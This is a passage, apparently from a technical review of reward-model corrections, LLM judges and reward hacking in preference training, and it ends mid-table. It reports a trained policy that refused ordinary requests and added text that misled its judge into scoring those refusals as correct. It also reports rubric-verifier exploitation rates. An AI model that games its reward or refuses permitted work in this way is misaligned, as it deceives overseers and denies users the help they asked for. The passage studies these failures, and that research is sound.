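Harmful substitution occurs here when the model uses its longer answers to add caveats and check details. Rewarding length had indirectly encouraged that caution, so removing the length reward makes the model more confident and less accurate.

The audit contains the same answers, original scores, corrected scores and true accuracies for all five models, so any statistic a team calculates from it is the same for all five. Knowing the true reward of every audited answer doesn't help, and neither does adding more features to the audit. The outcome depends on how features occur together in the starting model's answers, and the audit set doesn't contain that information.

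Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the answers stay in the same order, but a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty behaves as if the penalty had doubled.

The proof shows that audits cannot guarantee an outcome, but they may still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models in which audit accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. The proof also relies on the audit answers differing from the starting model's. If they come from the starting model, a team can reweight them to estimate what training will do, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

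The impossibility result doesn't apply to AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena because they evaluate the trained model's own answers. They can give evidence about whether quality rose or fell, but they don't measure changes in confidence or flattery.

### The measurements that separate them

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that two kinds of measurement on the trained policies are enough to identify the outcome: the difference in average true quality between the policies trained with and without the correction, and the difference between them in each remaining superficial feature. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, so it is much less surprising than the impossibility result, but teams can use it to decide where to measure. It also applies however the two policies were trained, so a team can use the same comparison after changing the loss or the data.

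But the test requires knowing the true quality of the trained policies' answers, which a team doesn't know for letters and advice. Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating it with a judge that doesn't share the training reward's specification. A profile therefore supplements a quality score from a strong model or from people, and depends on that score being sound.

The definition of substitution is also very broad, since it includes any increase or decrease in another superficial feature. In the published proof, the second feature decreases. A correction that made answers shorter, better and less flattering would count as a contaminated success, although most teams would welcome it.

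### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on ordinary user requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, and a penalty reduced the reward in proportion to length:

$$\text{reward} = R_{\text{Skywork}} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used length penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, so at the highest setting an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. Each setting had four random seeds, making twelve runs of 600 steps each. The runs used LoRA and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02.

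They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the models answer in their own words. For each TriviaQA question, the models also stated the probability that their answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the key. A separate test measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

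| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
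| Abandons correct answers | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below it gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at about their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no apparent harm.

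The results at $\lambda = 8$ are statistically significant, but the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would give a much narrower interval, so the four seeds must have given quite different results. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with pressure moving from length to confidence. They may be right, but stated confidence rose by only 4 points. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 with the strongest one, mostly because the model was wrong more often. Overcorrection would also explain much of this, if the penalty mainly damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues support their interpretation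 with earlier findings that reward models favour confident answers and penalise hedging. They suggest testing whether this reward model scored confident answers higher than others of the same length, but did not run that test.

The practical lesson about MMLU holds under either explanation. The experiment is less informative about judges because it doesn't include a win rate on ordinary requests. A strong judge reading the models' answers might have noticed the decline. The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

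Length penalties do not always cause this kind of harm. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a length penalty improved generalization, but the penalty applied only to successful answers, and only when enough of the group had succeeded. In the write-up *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a coauthor used GRPO with a length penalty on mathematics. They found some shortcuts but nothing they considered too concerning, and the models' reasoning became more faithful in a test that gave them hints. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, however, a penalty on long reasoning under a rubric reward cut a benchmark score from 24.6 to 20.9. The drop could be due to overcorrection or substitution, which the score alone cannot distinguish.

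### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference-based training and found none that reported enough evidence to establish that its mitigation worked. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from retests by Lamparth and colleagues. Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but did not adequately track other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the mitigation's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

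One of the twelve, RRM, trains the reward model on extra pairs in which an answer written for a different prompt is always labelled as worse. This raised a policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its answers shorter. That is strong evidence of improvement by ordinary standards, but length was the only feature the researchers tracked in the policy's answers. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence.

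The survey shows that measurement is incomplete, but it does not show that the corrections fail. Its standard for success is also demanding, since it requires evidence that none of the listed superficial features changed. A team choosing between recipes might reasonably accept some change in style to get RRM's 19-point gain.

### Choosing which behaviours to track

A profile can reveal changes only in the behaviours it measures. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding features such as formatting and hedging. They accept that even a long list can show only "no substitution within the measured panel."

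Software can suggest behaviours to measure. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a model that explains a reward model's preferences, and researchers can filter the explanations for reasons unrelated to quality. But an automated search can miss an important behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the same Skywork reward model that they used for training. Of 17 candidate features, it found 10 that the reward model scored highly and a strong language model rated poorly, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. The audit did not measure confidence, so a team that measured only the features it covered would have missed the rise in confidence in the length-penalty experiment.

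Someone also has to decide which features are superficial. A confident tone, for example, is appropriate when the model is right. Under Lamparth and colleagues' formal definition, a feature is relevant if it carries any information about quality that the other features don't. If length qualifies, a change in length doesn't count as substitution, even when most of the added text is padding.

Many behaviours are hard to measure without another judge. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users said they had. An LLM judge labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour, and the models separately gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether the poster was at fault. These two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of responses. Sycophantic responses were about 125 characters shorter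 than the others by the judge's labels, but not reliably different in length by the models' verdicts. A team could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a length penalty risks increasing sycophancy, depending on how it defines sycophancy.

### Chance differences

The more behaviours a team measures, the more likely at least one will appear to change by chance. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14% for three independent behaviours and 40% for ten. Testing eight changes to a recipe on ten behaviours would produce about four false alarms even if none of the changes had any effect.

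Lamparth and colleagues deliberately do not correct for the number of tests, because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a real substitution. That makes sense for a warning that leads to a closer look, but not for rejecting recipes, because a team that rejected every variant with a significant change would discard many harmless ones. A standard correction for 80 tests would require roughly 2.3 times as much data to detect the same effect. Much of that data would have to come from extra training runs, because more test questions cannot reduce the variation between seeds.

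Finding no significant change is also only weak evidence that a behaviour stayed the same. In the length-penalty experiment, the rate of abandoning correct answers was 0.58 without a penalty and 0.65 at $\lambda = 4$, with overlapping intervals. Lamparth and colleagues accurately report no significant change in sycophancy, but a real increase of several points could easily have gone undetected.

### When the profile has no winner

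Even perfect measurements may not settle which recipe to choose. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares two ways of reweighting a reward model's training data to reduce its biases, one tracking 3 quantities and the other 15. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench 2 |
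| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87.7 | 44.3 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| 3 quantities tracked | 71.7 | 57.9 | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| 15 quantities tracked | 86.6 | 51.0 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Tracking 3 quantities gave the largest gain on hard pairs but lost 16 points on easy ones. It also made the reward model much worse on prompts that test for unnecessary refusals. Tracking 15 avoided most of the loss on easy pairs and gave the best overall RM-Bench score, but it gave the worst score on RewardBench 2, where the original model scored highest. These scores are for reward models judging fixed answers, so they don't show what a policy would learn, but a team comparing trained policies on many behaviours would face the same kind of choice.

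A team could pick a winner by weighting each behaviour and adding up the results, but this turns the profile back into a single score, and the team may end up tuning its recipes to that score's flaws. It could instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum acceptable drop in factual accuracy, and choose the recipe with the best quality score among those within the limits. This resembles OpenAI's commitment to let concerns about behaviour block a release. Setting limits makes the trade-offs easier to inspect, but people still have to choose the limits. At $\lambda = 4$, for instance, answers were 8% shorter and TriviaQA accuracy was 4 points lower, though the drop in accuracy might be noise. A company that pays for every token and one that gives medical advice could reasonably make different decisions about that recipe.

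### What the recommendations cost

Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to test a correction by training a policy on it or using it to pick the best of several answers, and then report quality and other behaviours together. They also ask for the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, to reveal changes in scale. Because the same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, they recommend testing at least two models from different families.

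If quality falls, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If one beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and adjusting its strength won't help.

The behavioural tests take fairly little compute. Those in the length-penalty experiment need only a few thousand answers per model. Training takes much more. With two starting models and four seeds for each, every variant needs eight runs, so testing eight changes against a baseline takes 72 runs instead of nine. That is manageable for a small model trained with LoRA on one GPU. At the 16,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used for each of their longer ablations, the eight runs for a single variant would take 128,000 GPU-hours.

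Picking the best of many answers doesn't require fine-tuning the model, and Lamparth and colleagues used it to test the published length corrections. It is a rougher test because it can show which of the starting model's answers get the highest reward, but not habits that develop only during training.

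## Does the choice of scorer change which recipe wins?

Training many variants of a recipe takes a lot of compute, but grading the finished models again with a different scorer takes relatively little. If every scorer ranked the variants in the same order, a team could use the cheapest one. Researchers who have scored the same models in several ways find that scorers usually agree when one recipe is much better than another. They have also found some clear reversals, mostly after changes to style or to the source of the reward.

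### DPO and its relatives

Preference methods such as DPO make a good test case because researchers have proposed many variants and often compared them using judges alone. One of the best known is SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) lists 19 works on post-training and classes SimPO among eight whose main text relied entirely on LLM judges. Li compared SimPO with DPO on exact answers and got opposite results at two model sizes. But those were Qwen models trained on grade-school mathematics, so the results can't be compared with win rates for chat models that had a different starting point. A fair test would train the same starting model with each method on the same preference pairs, then change only the scorer.

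*Style Outweighs Substance* makes this kind of comparison for DPO and four related methods. It uses Arena-Hard as the judge benchmark and introduces SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests with known answers. Of the 152,380 questions in SOS-Bench, about 22,500 test what the paper calls world knowledge, which includes mathematics, code and reasoning, about 129,000 test safety, and only 740 test instruction following. The 95% intervals are therefore about ±0.5 points for world knowledge but ±3.5 points for instruction following.

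The team first measured the gain from applying DPO to three 8-billion-parameter Llama models already trained to imitate good answers. Each model is named after the example answers it imitated.

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
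| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO greatly improves the Arena-Hard score every time. On SOS-Bench, knowledge falls every time, safety rises substantially only for Magpie, and the changes in instruction following are within noise.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. Arena-Hard reports a win rate against an early version of GPT-4, and a weak model's win rate rises slowly at first. On the scale that Chatbot Arena uses, the rises from 4.3% to 12.4% and from 18.0% to 40.8% are both about 200 points, so Magpie's gain is no larger than Tulu's. Those points can't be converted into accuracy on a knowledge test. But the units can't explain why one score rose while the other fell. A more likely reason is that preference pairs mainly teach a model how to present an answer, which matters a lot in conversation and very little on a multiple-choice question.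 A team building a chat assistant might reasonably give up a point or two on a knowledge test for better conversation.

Human votes also diverge from tests with known answers. Across eight leading models, Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two large collections of such tests. The correlations for Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge, were 0.40 and 0.51. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that replacing the judge with people would reduce the disagreement, not eliminate it.

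The team then compared five preference methods on the UltraChat model.

| Method | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| RDPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

The order of the five methods on Arena-Hard is almost the reverse of their order on knowledge, but the rank correlation of −0.9 overstates the conflict. RDPO, DPO and IPO are within half a point of each other on knowledge, and the differences in instruction following could all be chance. The clearest reversal is between ORPO and IPO. ORPO leads by 2.3 points on knowledge but trails by 4.2 on Arena-Hard and 5.4 on safety. The Arena-Hard judge therefore ranks these two methods the same way as the exact-answer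 safety tests and the opposite way from the exact-answer knowledge tests. A team that dropped the judge would still have to decide whether knowledge or safety mattered more.

Even this pair warrants caution, for two reasons. The team classes ORPO as an imitation-stage method, so it may differ from the others in more than its preference loss. The two tables also give different scores for what appear to be the same models. UltraChat's Arena-Hard score before preference training is 9.2 in one and 4.4 in the other, and its safety score after DPO is 48.5 in one and 46.8 in the other. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern, but gaps of a point or two are weak evidence.

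### What moves the judge

To find out what the judges were responding to, the same team asked four of them to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. On average, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The high correlation with style could mean that style drove the overall scores, or that the judges raised the style scores of answers they rated highly overall.

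A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. *Style Outweighs Substance* altered all of one model's answers in the same way and had a judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in judge score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

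Some of these penalties are fair. Most people would dislike an obnoxious assistant, and extreme compression can remove useful content. The small penalty for false facts is harder to defend, because a recipe could introduce an error into every answer and still win if it also improved the tone.

### Two judges and a panel of people

Judges also disagree with each other. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to answer the way people do in each kind of exchange. Its method, HDPO, adds a term to DPO that favours answers whose length and style fall within the range of human answers to similar requests. The paper compared HDPO with ordinary DPO, ordinary imitation (Full-SFT), and imitation that gives each kind of exchange equal weight (Bucket-SFT). Two judges, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, rated the answers on eight qualities, and the paper combined these ratings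 into a score out of 100.

On the smallest Qwen model's Chinese answers, HDPO ranked last of five under the Qwen judge, with 59.8, and first under the Llama judge, with 83.3. Bucket-SFT scored 85.1 and 83.0, so HDPO trailed it by 25.3 points under the Qwen judge and led it by 0.3 under the Llama judge. Overlap with reference answers supports the Llama judge here, at 0.45 for HDPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.20 for the untuned model.

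This case is unusual. In the other seven combinations of model and language, HDPO had the same rank under both judges, if we count one tie as a match. The judges also ranked Full-SFT and Bucket-SFT in opposite orders twice, but the differences were less than a point each time.

Human raters provide a third ranking. They scored 100 English answers per method, 25 from each of four models. The next table compares their ratings with the judges' overall scores, averaged over the same four models.

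| Method | People (out of 5) | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDPO | 4.81 | 64 | 68 |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.72 | 77 | 72 |
| Full-SFT | 4.50 | 77 | 73 |
| Untuned model | 3.75 | 58 | 58 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 72 | 67 |

Both judges score DPO about 10 points or more above the untuned model, while people rate it clearly below. A team that checked one judge against the other would have seen that they agreed and concluded that DPO had helped. In Chinese, both judges and people rated DPO's answers worse on average than the untuned model's, so the judges don't always favor DPO.

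People rated HDPO highest, but its lead over Bucket-SFT is too small to mean much. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that the judges gave HDPO lower scores because they favour answers that are close to a single reference or in a familiar assistant style. This is plausible because many of the human answers in the paper's question-answering data are only a few words long. But Sai Teja and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and HDPO is their own method.

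### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

The reward is often the most important part of a recipe, but testing each candidate reward means training a policy with it. Teams would rather pick the reward model that most often prefers the better answer on a benchmark. Frick and colleagues found that only some measures of this kind predicted how people rated their nine policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark built to test how far this shortcut works. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer from four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

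A reward model's benchmark score was a good predictor of the quality of its choices in best-of-n sampling, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues measured this by having 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, code and factual recall.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO, which was run with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a DPO model scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark could rule out bad choices, but above that level a higher score brought no clear benefit.

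Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help the policy at all. They were built from a different starting model than the policy, even though both came from the same wider family. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

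Best-of-n is an easier test because the reward model only has to rank answers from a fixed policy. In PPO, the policy moves toward whatever scores well, and the size of the score differences matters as well as the ranking.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that scored almost the same on three benchmarks but trained very different policies. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on the first benchmark, 88.5% and 87.9% on the second, and 65.1% and 65.2% on the third. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

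Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge compares a kind answer with a clinical one. The judge can correctly pick the kind answer, but because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations on the first benchmark and rejected the reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

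Lai and colleagues then compared judges by how well the policies trained with them performed. Accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance, depending on the benchmark, while a stricter score that also required a sound reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Accuracy's correlation was low largely because of RRM-32B, whose failure it did not predict. Among the other six judges, accuracy was a fair guide, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81.

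With those six judges, too, the winner can depend on the choice of tests. Lai and colleagues trained some of the judges to give correct verdicts and others to give correct verdicts for sound reasons. The table shows each policy's average results on five tests with exact answers and three scored by LLM judges.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Exact-answer tests | Judged tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
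| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, no extra training | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, no extra training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Every policy gained at least 12 points on the judged tests and lost a little on the exact-answer tests. Among the 8B judges, the one with no extra training ranked first on the exact-answer tests and last on the judged tests. Among the 14B judges, the one trained on reasons ranked first on both.

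The 8B reversal is weakly supported, because it depends mainly on a test of precise instructions (35.0 and 26.9), while the coding test favoured the judge trained on reasons. Lai and colleagues rank the policies by the average of all eight tests, and the judged scores largely determine that ranking because they changed much more than the others. That weighting is reasonable for a policy trained on chat requests, but a team that cared more about mathematics or precise instructions might choose differently.

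### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also fail without being exploited, by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - \bar{r})^2\right]$$

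Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over the policy's answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure their spread. Suppose a policy produces four answers equally often, and two reward models score them on the same scale.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
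| 2 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly and model B gets one wrong, but the variance of A's rewards is 0.000125, compared with 0.065 for B. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, so true quality initially rises 20 times as fast under B.

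Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 520, so this lower bound on training time is about eight times as long for A. Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

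Which reward model is the better teacher also depends on the policy. If the policy produced only answers 2 and 3, model B would push it in the wrong direction. A benchmark that tests reward models on other models' answers can't show this, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' results depended on where the reward model came from.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove A's disadvantage and even put it slightly ahead, but would also magnify any errors in A's scores. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO.

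Xie, Zhao and colleagues may have seen this effect in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They attached a small classifier to each of four Qwen3 models and trained it to predict GPT-4o's verdicts on rubric items. They then used each classifier to supply the GRPO reward for the same starting policy, and had GPT-4o score the trained policies on 100 science questions.

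| Size of judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (F1) | Score of trained policy (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy. Each judge was used in only one training run, so most of these differences could be noise, but the gap between the 1.7B and 8B judges is probably too large to come from the choice of questions alone. Late in training, the 8B judge gave almost every answer full marks. The standard deviation of its rewards within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B judge.

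Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judge left GRPO with too little variation to learn from. Training could also have caused the lack of variation. They measured it after 800 steps, by which time the policy might have learned to write answers that the judge always accepted. One answer from that policy was full of stray formatting and got zero from GPT-4o, which fits exploitation of the judge at least as well as it fits their explanation. Measuring the variation at the start of training would help to separate the two explanations.

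### Reversals and noise

Counting reversals makes scorers look less reliable than they are. If two recipes are equally good and two scorers' errors are independent, the scorers will pick different winners half the time. A reversal is informative only when the gap each scorer finds between the recipes is larger than that scorer's noise. The reversals for ORPO against IPO and for DPO against the untuned English models in *PolyAlign* probably meet this condition, but the two disagreements about Full-SFT and Bucket-SFT do not.

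Large improvements tend to hold up when the scorer changes. Xie and colleagues' best policy raised the GPT-4o score from 0.232 to 0.643. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred its answer 72 times and the starting policy's 6 times. GPT-4o scored its answer higher 80 times and lower 9 times. The team members and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of the 72 pairs where both had a preference. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In *PolyAlign*, both judges and the human raters put ordinary imitation far above no tuning.

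### Which changes are most exposed

It is risky to judge changes to length and style with a single scorer, because scorers differ most on those features. HDPO changes both by design, and its rank ranges from first to last depending on the scorer. Preference losses such as DPO and IPO can also change style a great deal, even though they look like purely technical choices. The size of the change depends on how hard they push the policy toward the preferred answers.

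The choice of scorer matters at least as much when recipes use different reward sources. A new reward can change the policy's behavior, and it may also match the evaluation judge's preferences more closely than the old one did. In that case the score rises whether or not the answers improve. Benchmark accuracy can help shortlist reward models, but the final choice requires training policies with them and evaluating those policies with more than one kind of test.

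Changes that help a policy learn from any reward should be safer. The best-supported example is learning from fresh answers, which helped under both kinds of scoring in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Higher numerical precision is probably another example.

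## Does a separate judge stay reliable as training continues?

A separate reference judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. That is a reasonable assumption early in training, while the policy still writes ordinary answers. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether it continues to hold by tracking both judges' scores over hundreds of training steps.

### A gold judge that a policy learned to fool

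Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, from 0 to 9, for about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first. They were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation, and then trained with RL, which mainly fixed formatting errors.

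These judges supplied the GRPO reward for three starting policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested. The separate judge was useful here because it revealed a decline that the training judge's scores did not show.

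With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A team with only these scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The judge's instructions already included a rule to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

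The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, even though that benchmark uses different prompts, a different judge (GPT-4.1) and pairwise comparisons instead of scores. On creative writing it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is nine times the policy's size, scored 15.5%.

The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level. But technical prompts don't by themselves prevent a policy from misleading the judge. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by misleading the judge.

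It is less clear whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to pin down.

### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's on 738 examples. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

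| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, non-reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose |

The top two judges are almost equally accurate, as are the bottom two, but within each pair the gold scores rose with one judge and fell with the other. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the gold scores still fell. In both pairs, the gold scores rose only with the judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

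Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning. Policies exploited the version that averaged 43 tokens of thinking more severely than the one that averaged 200. Policies trained against either version had lower gold scores than those trained against the original judge, which averaged 982 tokens. An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge brought only small gains.

Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. Their results could also mean that distillation copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. A policy that learned to fool the distilled judge would then also have learned to fool the gold judge. If so, training a judge to reason more like the gold judge makes the two less independent, and a rising gold-judge score becomes weaker evidence of improvement. The experiment can't separate these explanations,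 because every distilled judge learned from the same model that scored the policies.

### Counting the credit that a panel rejects

A team can rely less on a single reference judge by using a panel. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check policies trained on rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge, called the verifier, supplied the reward.

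There were four main runs, one for each combination of subject and verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, the model that had served as Liu and colleagues' gold judge. All the other training settings were the same. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts and looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

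$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If all three panel judges reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1, the exploitation rate is 4/8, or 50%. Credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel judge accepts the criterion. This makes the measure conservative, which is useful because GPT-5.4 and both verifiers come from OpenAI and could share some mistakes.

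| Training verifier | Agreement with panel: medicine, science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
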